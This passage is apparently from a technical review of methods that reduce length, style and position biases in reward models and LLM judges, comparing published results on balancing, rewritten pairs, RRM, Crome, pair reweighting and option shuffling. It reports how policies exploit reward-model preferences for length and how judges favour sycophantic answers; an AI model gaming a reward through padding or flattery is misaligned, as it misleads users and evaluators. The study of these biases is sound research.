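| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

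On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but also most of the reward model's skill, leaving its accuracy at 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack, accuracy fell by 8 points but stayed well above chance. The slightly negative correlations on both datasets fit the worked example, where dropping pairs creates a small preference for short responses.

On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is harder to remove than one would expect from an imbalance in the counts. Another possibility is that the reward model relies on features that usually come with length, such as extra suggestions, which balancing does not remove.

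Random pairing was the only change that reduced the correlation everywhere without lowering accuracy, although it wasn't designed to target length. It may have worked partly in the same way as flipped pairs, because the responses chosen in the original pairs are longer on average and are the rejected ones in the added pairs.

The policies gave mixed results too. On Stack, balancing cut the average response from 257 tokens to 148, which was shorter than before reinforcement learning. The simulated judge preferred the new policy to the standard one in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the average fell from 94 tokens to 82, but the judge preferred the new policy only 44% of the time. With random pairing, the judge preferred the new policy 58% of the time on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues concluded that no intervention worked in every setting. The models are now several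 years old, and the simulated judge may itself have favoured longer responses.

### Rewriting responses to a different length

Balancing uses pairs that people have already compared. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead had GPT-4o-mini write new responses, changing either the length or the content and keeping the other roughly fixed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, had doubted that this was practical, because it is very hard to shorten a response from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else.

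Kim and colleagues sorted responses into five length categories and sampled 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won. For each response they generated two kinds of variant. Content-fixed variants add or remove filler, repetition and redundant sentences. Length-fixed variants change the content, for example by removing details or substituting information, but stay in the same length category. A small classifier checked whether the meaning had been preserved or changed as intended. This produced about 940,000 variants.

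They then looked for pairs in which length seemed to decide the outcome. Suppose a reward model scores a long response A above a shorter response B. The team replaces A with a variant A′, which has the same content at about B's length, and scores the pair again. If B now scores higher, the preference has flipped. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as biased when more than half of the variants caused a flip. By this measure, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were biased.

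Each flip became a training pair in which B beats A′. The team added pairs in which A beats a version of itself with equal length but worse content, for a total of 412,286 pairs. The label for B comes from the reward model's second judgement, not from a person. If shortening A removed something important, B may be the better response, and the flip doesn't show that A originally won because of its length.

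The two responses in each of these pairs have about the same length, unlike the responses in a tie. In the linear model described earlier, training on such a pair doesn't change the length weight. These pairs don't teach a new reward model a length bias, but they also don't directly correct an existing one.

The results partly fit this account. Kim and colleagues began with an existing reward model that was right on only 24.9% of pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter response. Retraining all its weights raised its accuracy on these pairs to 49.3%, but training only a small set of added weights on the same data left it at 24.8%.

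They also built their own version of ODIN, a method published by Chen, Zhu and colleagues in 2024. ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and discards the length output before training the policy. The table compares four reward models and the policies trained with them. The win rates are against Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023.

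| Reward model | Accuracy when shorter is better | RewardBench average | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length of the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 24.9% | 48.6% | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Existing model retrained on the new pairs | 49.3% | 50.6% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |
| New model trained on the new pairs | 50.8% | 48.6% | 36.1% | 30.7% | 1,072 |

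The accuracy figures are weak evidence. A reward model that assigned random scores would get about 50% on both measures, the same as the retrained one. In the chat category, where the existing model scored above chance, retraining lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 49.1%. On a harder version of the benchmark, Kim and colleagues report an average of 25.0% for the existing model and 27.6% for the retrained one. But the existing model's five category scores average 29.3%, which would put it ahead.

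The policy results are better evidence for the method. Responses became about half as long, and both win rates rose. The ODIN policy's responses were about as short, but it did much worse, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. It's unclear how a reward model with chance-level accuracy could have led to a better policy. Perhaps it ranks the policy's own responses more accurately than benchmark pairs, but Kim and colleagues don't test this.

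### Stating the desired length in the prompt

Users sometimes ask for a response of a particular length, and a reward model that ignores length can't tell whether a response fits the request. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed adding length limits to training prompts. Suppose a 200-word answer was chosen over an 80-word one. If the developer adds "answer in at most 100 words" to the prompt, the shorter answer becomes the chosen one. If the limit is 300 words, both answers comply and the original label stays the same.

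The choice of length instructions affects how often the longer response wins. If the 1,000 pairs from the earlier example each appear twice, once with a generous upper limit and once with a limit that only the shorter response meets, the longer response wins 650 of 2,000 pairs, or 32.5%. For pairs that the shorter response originally won, the developer can fix this by replacing the tighter limit with a minimum length that only the longer response meets. Each response then wins once per pair, so the longer response wins half the time, whatever the original imbalance was.

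Length helps predict the preferred response in this data only when combined with the instruction, so the model has to compare a response's length with the limit. The reversed pairs also teach the model that breaking the limit outweighs any advantage in accuracy, which may be a stronger rule than a developer intends.

A reward model trained this way could learn to enforce stated length limits but still prefer long responses when a prompt doesn't mention length. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by training the reward model to distinguish people's content preferences from the prompt's length requirements. In preliminary tests, fine-tuned models consistently had trouble following explicit length instructions, even though their length bias suggests that they can detect length. The same augmented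 data can be used to train a reward model or, through a version of DPO, the policy.

### When longer answers are better

Most prompts contain no length instruction, but people still want longer answers to some than to others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that balancing is therefore too blunt. They expect readers to want a detailed answer to "Explain to me like I'm five" but a short one to a question about what makes garlic spicy.

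They trained reward models on WebGPT with four methods: ordinary training, balancing in steps of 10 tokens, ODIN and an adaptive method of their own. Balancing lowered overall accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1% and raised the error rate on what they call length-sensitive data from 19.5% to 44.3%.

Bu and colleagues called a pair length-sensitive if the longer response had won and length-neutral if the shorter one had, without judging whether the prompt needed a long answer. A reward model that always picks the longer response makes no errors on length-sensitive data, so any method that reduces length bias will probably increase errors there. That increase doesn't show that balancing harms answers to questions that need detail.

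The table converts their error rates into accuracy and includes the average of the two groups, which is roughly the accuracy each model would have if the longer response were preferred in half the pairs.

| Method | Overall | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
| Balancing | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
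| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With the two groups weighted equally, balancing does slightly better than ordinary training. Its lower overall accuracy is therefore due to the test set, where longer responses win more often and favoring length raises accuracy. A preference for length is useful for scoring new pairs from the same source, but much less useful for training a policy, which can make any response longer without making it better.

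The adaptive method gives better support to the argument that length carries information. Like ODIN, it separates a quality score $r_q$ from a length score $r_\ell$, but it keeps both and lets the prompt set the weight of the second:

$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_\ell(x,y)$$

The weight $g(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so length can matter for requests for explanations but not for simple factual questions. The correlation between people's ratings and length varied across questions from four online forums, including ones about academia and baking. The adaptive model's reliance on length followed that variation more closely than the other models' did.

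It beat balancing and ODIN on every dataset and base model that Bu and colleagues tried. Compared with ordinary training, it was more accurate on WebGPT and on a set of Anthropic conversations, but less accurate on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%) and with two other base models. On accuracy alone, it is therefore not consistently better than an uncorrected reward model.

Balancing did look harmful once a policy was trained on the reward. The policy's responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary training raised the average to 261. When GPT-4o compared the two policies, it preferred the balanced one 25% of the time and the ordinary one 45%. On prompts where the shorter response had originally won, the two were nearly level, at 30% and 34%. The adaptive policy averaged 228 tokens and won 37% to 28%. Bu and colleagues didn't correct these figures for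 the judge's bias toward longer responses, which puts the balanced policy at a disadvantage because its responses are about half as long as the ordinary policy's. Still, the balanced policy probably overcorrected, since its responses ended up much shorter than they were before reinforcement learning.

### Changing the reward model instead of the data

ODIN and the adaptive method keep the original training pairs but change how the reward model uses them. Two other methods from 2025 do the same, so they don't need rewritten responses.

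Zhao and colleagues' bias fitting accounts for the curved relation between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from response length alone. Next, they retrain the reward model with a penalty for agreement between its scores and those predictions, alternating between training the two networks every eight steps to keep the predictions current. The reward model became less accurate when the preferred response was longer, more accurate when it was shorter, and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overall drop as the model no longer using length as a shortcut, which is consistent with longer responses being favored in the test set.

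Wang and colleagues use causal regularisation. They sort responses into length categories and add a penalty to the training loss whenever the distribution of rewards differs between categories. If length is unrelated to quality in the data, a reward model that ignores length will avoid the penalty. But if longer responses are better on average, the penalty pushes the model to remove that difference from its rewards. A second version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, so chosen responses can still score higher as a group even when more of them are long.

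A model that satisfies the condition may still depend on length. It could overrate padded answers to one kind of question and underrate them for another, with the two errors cancelling within each length category. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for ignoring length. Counterfactual pairs can expose such errors because they change the length of one response at a time, provided the rewriting preserves the content.

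Developers can also correct for length after the reward model is trained. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the effect of length from a batch of scored responses and removes it. A length penalty during reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, but Lamparth and colleagues found that the one they tested also made the policy overconfident.

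## Rewritten response pairs for several style cues at once

Besides overrating length, reward models tend to give higher scores to answers with bullet points, technical vocabulary or broad claims that commit to little. One remedy is to have a language model add such a cue to a rejected response and then train the reward model to keep scoring it below the preferred one. In the main test of this method, reward models moved closer to people's judgements on jargon and vagueness but not on structure, which people like. Two other methods, RRM and Crome, don't need a list of cues. Another approach changes how much each existing pair counts instead of writing new responses.

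### Adding one cue at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five cues: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (validating the user's view) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). To measure how much a reward model relies on a cue, they needed pairs of responses that differ in that cue and little else.

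A single rewrite may change more than the intended cue. If GPT-4o adds jargon to an answer, it may also tidy the grammar or make the tone more formal. The team therefore used a protocol called RATE, which rewrites each answer twice. GPT-4o adds the cue to the original answer, then removes it from the result. The team then compared the two rewrites with each other and left the original out of the comparison.

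Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for jargon and 0.5 for the polish that any GPT-4o rewrite adds. The rewrite with jargon then scores 0.8 points above the original, but only 0.3 above a second rewrite that removes the jargon and keeps the polish. Comparing the two rewrites cancels only the side effects they share. If adding jargon lengthens the answer and removing it shortens the answer, the two rewrites still differ in length.

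The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that state an opinion, and for vagueness they used research questions about language processing. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and the majority verdict counted. The authors judged the vagueness pairs, and crowdworkers judged the pairs for the other four cues.

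Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model prefers the version with the cue in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of people. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

A good reward model's skew should match the people's skew, which is the average of $h_i$ and need not be 50%. Matching skews are not enough, though. If the people prefer the cue in five of ten pairs and the model prefers it in the other five, the skew gap is zero but the miscalibration is 100%.

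### What people and reward models preferred

The team tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the public Skywork preference dataset. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people preferred it. Averaged over the five cues, the skew gap was 20.5 points and miscalibration was 39.4%.

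Some of that miscalibration probably comes from the human verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. Judges choosing at random between the two responses would average 75%. The rate was 85.7% for vagueness and 80.7% for structure, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Judges could also vote for a tie, which lowers the rate, but for sycophancy and length the verdict on any single pair carries little information. The skews are more reliable because they average over all the pairs.

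When used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did.

To look for the source of these preferences, the team examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%.

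These two figures are similar, but in the controlled pairs people still liked structure when little else changed and rejected added jargon about four times in five. People probably prefer jargon in ordinary data because those who know a subject use its vocabulary, so it accompanies good content without improving the answer. The two groups of raters differ, which may explain part of the contrast.

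### Training against the added cue

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given cue. They used GPT-4o to add the cue to the rejected response and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data close to natural conversations.

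The average skew gap fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points and miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, while average RewardBench scores hardly changed. The results vary a good deal by cue. The table gives changes in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
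| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Vagueness and jargon account for all of the average reduction in miscalibration. Miscalibration on the other three cues rose slightly on average, although none of the three changes is clearly different from zero.

The team also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Skew fell to 45.2% for length and to just over 23% for jargon, about as far as with separate training. For vagueness it fell from about 61% to 38.5%, whereas separate training with twice as many pairs brought it to about 31%. The average RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%. The fixes for these three cues therefore interfered little with each other, but the team left out the two cues that had responded badly.

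### Dislike instead of indifference

The design of the pairs explains much of this pattern. In these flipped pairs, the response with the added cue is always rejected, and the chosen response was already better. Training therefore keeps lowering the score for the cue and can lower it too far.

That push was useful for jargon. People preferred the jargon version only 21% of the time, so a reward model with no preference either way would still favour it too often. For structure, the reward models already matched people's preferences, and training moved them away, raising miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection and give the same explanation for sycophancy, where the reward models had been below the human rate before training.

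Training on ties wouldn't have solved the problem for structure either. It aims for equal scores, which means a skew near 50%, but people preferred the structured version about nine times in ten. If readers find a list easier to use, structure is partly a core feature, and a reward model that ignores it misses part of a response's quality. An alternative would be to have people judge a sample of the rewritten pairs and train on their verdicts, so that the target for each cue is the rate at which people prefer it. The verdicts on length were noisy, which suggests that this would take more than three judges per pair.

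### Pairing responses with the wrong prompt

Every method so far starts from a cue that someone has named. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried in *RRM* to weaken all cues that depend on the response alone, including ones nobody has noticed. They point out that both responses in an ordinary preference pair address the same prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner without using the prompt.

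Their recipe, the robust reward model or RRM, needs no rewriting. The developer shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four responses to two other prompts. Six responses make 15 pairs, which the developer labels by three rules:

| Pair shown under the original prompt | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses belong to the prompt | 1 | The original winner wins |
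| One belongs to the prompt, one doesn't | 8 | The one that belongs wins |
| Neither belongs to the prompt | 6 | Tie |

Suppose winners average 200 words and losers 100. In the eight pairs of the middle row, the prompt's own winner and its own loser each win four times, so the winning side averages 150 words. The losing side is half winners and half losers from other prompts, so it also averages 150. The same holds for bold text, emojis or any other property of a response, because the shuffling doesn't depend on any of them. Singhal and colleagues' random pairing, which reduced length correlation on all three of their datasets, was a smaller version of this idea.

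Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9b-it as a pairwise reward model, which takes both responses as input together and predicts which is better. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. They also trained two policies with DPO, one using the old reward model and one using the new. The policy from the new model scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers out of 10, compared with 7.27 for the other policy. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.49%, compared with 33.46%.

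The paper also offers a proof that training on this data removes the causal link from surface features to the predicted preference, but the added pairs don't guarantee that result. A reward model could first check whether each response is about the prompt and, if both are, pick the longer one. It would get all 14 added pairs right and still rely on length wherever length matters in practice. The method depends on this two-step rule being harder for the network to learn than giving length less weight everywhere. The benchmark gains suggest that training does reduce the weight on length to some extent.

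### Changing the quality of a response

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, keep the ties between off-topic responses but replace the easy comparisons of on-topic with off-topic responses. Their method, Crome, works in five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the question and sample answers and names five attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality.
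2. For a rejected answer, it writes a version that improves one attribute and leaves the rest alone. The improved version beats the original.
3. For a chosen answer, it writes a version that is worse on one attribute. The original beats the worsened version.
4. The developer takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, puts them under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
5. A reward model trained only on the original data predicts each new pair, and the developer keeps the pair if the prediction misses the target by more than 0.2.

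The last step keeps only ties in which the old reward model scores one response clearly higher, because the target for ties is 0.5. Moya and colleagues similarly choose ties by how far one response outscores the other.

The source data was UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 preference pairs. After filtering, the training set was about 3.5 times as large as the original. The table gives accuracy for pairwise reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. The first column shows accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and the last shows accuracy on reWordBench, which the team rebuilt because Wu and colleagues had not released it.

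| Training data | UltraFeedback | RewardBench average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

For reward models that score one response at a time, the methods ranked in the same order on average, although RRM scored higher than Crome on difficult chat (69.2% against 65.8%).

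The gains on safety and reasoning don't necessarily reflect less reliance on spurious cues. Gemini wrote Crome's improved and worsened answers, and the reward model may have learned from them some of what makes an answer safe or correct. The results on altered responses in reWordBench are better evidence of robustness. When the team replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, an open model, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. The team takes the remaining lead as a sign that the method matters, not just the strength of the model that writes the data. That seems right, but the smaller lead suggests that the model's strength matters too.

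### Best-of-n results for Crome

Srivastava and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of $n$ responses to 2,985 RewardBench prompts. GPT-4 compared the picks.

| Responses per prompt | Crome's pick wins | RRM's pick wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |

Crome's margin grows with $n$ only because ties become rarer. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons in which GPT-4 picked a winner, at every value of $n$. Its results against the standard reward model are nearly the same as its results against RRM, so RRM seems to have had little advantage over ordinary training in this test. GPT-4 may also favour long or heavily formatted answers, in which case its judgments would understate what a reward model gains by ignoring those cues.

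On harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, selecting from more answers made the chosen answers less safe under all three reward models. With Crome, the chosen answers complied with the request 32.2% of the time at $n = 2$ and 39.4% at $n = 32$. The rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model and from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM. The increase was about two points smaller with Crome, without many more refusals of harmless prompts.

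*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes this family of methods as often effective but ad hoc. Crome does have a theorem that bounds the error, but it assumes that rewriting changes exactly one quality attribute and that this change never alters a surface feature, which isn't true of real rewriting models.

### What a rewriting model changes by accident

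Bharadwaj and colleagues' illustrations show how hard it is to change one feature of a response without changing others. Their short answer on the benefits of exercise lists better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, which adds information and jargon as well as length. In their example of vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled headings. A reward model that prefers the vague answer may be responding to its layout.

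Double rewriting deals with the side effects of rewriting in general, but it doesn't remove these differences, because they come and go with the cue. As an example of such side effects, Srivastava and colleagues report that the RATE paper found language models often add formality or strip out HTML tags when asked to change something else.

Training on rewritten pairs can turn side effects of the rewriting into new cues. In the fine-tuning data for the five cues, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response, so a reward model could learn to penalise signs of a GPT-4o rewrite. The skew test can't detect this because GPT-4o wrote both versions in that test. RewardBench scores stayed steady, which is some reassurance.

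Crome avoids that problem because the rewritten answer wins when Gemini improves it and loses when Gemini makes it worse, but its data can strengthen the length cue. If Gemini makes an answer more complete by lengthening it and less complete by shortening it, the longer version wins both kinds of pair. Srivastava and colleagues expect side effects like this, so they include the rewritten answers in the ties under unrelated questions, where the same difference in length comes with no difference in quality. But they say these ties teach the reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, and that is the two-step rule that lets a cue survive among on-topic answers.

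They also tried two kinds of tie that use on-topic answers. One pairs an answer with its paraphrase. The other rewrites a rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style. Both rely on the rewriting model to keep the quality equal, and the team found that the content never matched perfectly. All three kinds of tie beat training without ties. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average, while ties with matched content did best on reWordBench, perhaps because they directly contradict the two-step rule.

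Developers can catch some faults by measuring every known cue before and after each rewrite and dropping pairs in which a second cue also changed. This check misses cues that no one has thought to measure.

### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweight existing preference pairs instead of generating new text. They calculate a weight for each pair so that retraining makes the reward model rely less on style.

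The rewritten response pairs are modeled on a benchmark called RM-Bench. For RM-Bench, a language model rewrote each response in plainer styles, so every answer has a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. The better answer has the richer style on the Easy split, the same style as the worse answer on the Normal split, and the plainer style on the Hard split. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

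The next step is to estimate how each training pair affects each split. The team samples many slightly different versions of the trained reward model that still fit the training data. If versions with a lower loss on a certain training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard split, then giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. For pair $j$ and split $i$, this susceptibility is

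$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the loss on the split.

The team then chooses a target $d\mu$, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard. The pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest change of weights that should produce this shift, and pair $j$ gets the weight

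$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^\dagger d\mu)_j$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. When a weight is negative, the team swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which can turn an ordinary pair into a flipped one. The team swapped 5.3% of the 74,508 Skywork pairs when the target was three losses, one per split, and 18.1% when the target was fifteen losses, which also separate the splits by subject.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
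|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three-loss target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With the three-loss target, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0, so the reward model relied less on style but became no better at judging content. The gap vanished on chat questions but stayed at 44 points on programming questions.

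One side effect appeared on RM-Bench's safe questions that sound dangerous, where a full answer should beat a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27 because they reward length, but they also help train the reward model not to favour needless refusals. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and left the gain on Hard intact. The team could find the cause by looking at the data because each weight belongs to a particular pair.

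The evaluation favours the method because the team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. RM-Bench also relies on machine rewriting, so any feature that changed along with the style becomes part of the target. There is no direct comparison with Crome, because Srivastava's team did not test it on RM-Bench.

Reweighting needs training data that already contains suitable pairs, as Skywork does. Part of Skywork comes from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias, and reweighting gave those pairs more weight than average. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, but the weights can be reused within a model family. Weights from Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

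*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) sets the neurons that track five style cues to their median values instead of retraining the model. These neurons are under 2% of the total, and the intervention has small and mixed effects on reward-model benchmarks.

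## Shuffled answer orders against position bias

Position is the easiest cue to change by itself. Moving the correct option from C to A leaves its wording intact, so a program can produce the training example and its label without a rewriting model. But shuffled training data removes only part of the bias. In one experiment, training a judge on every pair in both orders, instead of in one random order, reduced contradictory verdicts on one benchmark but not on another. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders worked better. Developers can also average a model's answers over several orders, which needs no training but requires running the model several times per question.

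### Why the right answer stays the same

Putting answer options in random order keeps position from predicting the correct answer, as it did for "Agree" and "Disagree" in Wei and colleagues' data. A program can reorder the options and update the correct letter, so nobody has to check whether a rewrite preserved the meaning. For example, if a question asks for the capital of Australia and the program moves Canberra from third place to first, the answer changes from C to A.

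Shuffling can cause problems in some examples. "All of the above" makes sense only as the last option, and "both A and C" can become wrong when the options move. Dates and amounts usually appear in ascending order, so shuffling them gives a valid but unusual question. If the training target includes an explanation, such as "Assistant 1 is more accurate", the program has to change the number there too. A text search can find most of these cases, and the developer can then drop them or keep their original order.

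Position bias affects models that answer multiple-choice questions, judges that compare two responses, and models that search several documents for an answer. Ordinary reward models score one response at a time, so they can't have a position bias between responses.

### Position, label and order

A model that picks A too often may prefer the first position or the letter "A". It may also change its answer with the order without preferring any position. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, measure position bias and order sensitivity separately. Let $P(\cdot \mid x,\sigma)$ be the model's probabilities for the answers to question $x$ when the options are in order $\sigma$. Let $\bar p$ be the average probability the model gives to each position over all possible orders, whichever option is there. With $D$ as a distance between distributions and $U$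 as the uniform distribution,

$$\text{position bias} = D(\bar p,\, U), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\sigma'}\, D\big(P(\cdot \mid x,\sigma),\, P(\cdot \mid x,\sigma')\big)$$

A model that ignores the order of the options scores zero on both measures, but a model with zero position bias can still depend on order. Suppose a model always picks the option listed just after a certain wrong one, or the first option if the wrong one is last. Over all orders it picks every position equally often, so its position bias is zero, but its answer depends entirely on the order.

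Neither measure isolates label bias, because A normally comes first. A tester could isolate it by shuffling the letters separately, so that the options are labelled C, A, D, B, and comparing the average probability of each letter with the uniform distribution. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) ran a simpler test on Claude 3 Haiku, an older small model. They removed the labels, shuffled the options, or did both, and measured how far the model's picks diverged from an even spread. The divergence fell from 0.0191 to 0.0101 without labels and to 0.0033 with shuffled options. With both changes it fell to 0.0018, but accuracy dropped from 67.6% to 23.8%, which is about what guessing would give. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer use shortcuts, but each change alone lowered accuracy by at most three points. An error in matching the unlabelled, shuffled answers to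 the key therefore seems at least as likely an explanation for the drop.

Label style also affects accuracy. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested questions with several correct options. Three models got an average of 35.5% of questions completely right with the labels 1/2/3/4 and 30.7% with a/b/c/d.

Researchers use several other measures, most of which mix position with label:

| Measure | What it records | Needs correct answers? |
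|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Best minus worst accuracy as the correct option moves through the positions | Yes |
| Spread of recalls | Standard deviation of accuracy across questions whose answer is A, B, C and so on | Yes |
| Fluctuation rate | Share of questions on which reversing the options changes the answer | No |
| Permutation bias metric | Variance of each option's probability over all orders, averaged over the options | No |
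| Verdict flips | Share of pairs on which swapping the responses changes the judge's choice | No |

### How common position bias is

The bias is smaller in large recent models than in small ones, but it persists. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and GPT families on the MMLU exam questions. They ran the test four times, with every correct answer at A, then at B, C and D. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points. The models were not in "thinking" mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning first, although two of the prompts asked for step-by-step answers. The last column averages the results for Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

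| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples | Step by step, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
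| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale greatly reduces the bias. The smallest model is clearly the most biased, but among the larger models bias is only loosely related to size. Across the four English prompts, Qwen3-32B's gap averages 3.8 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4, which has about 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese is 20.8 points.

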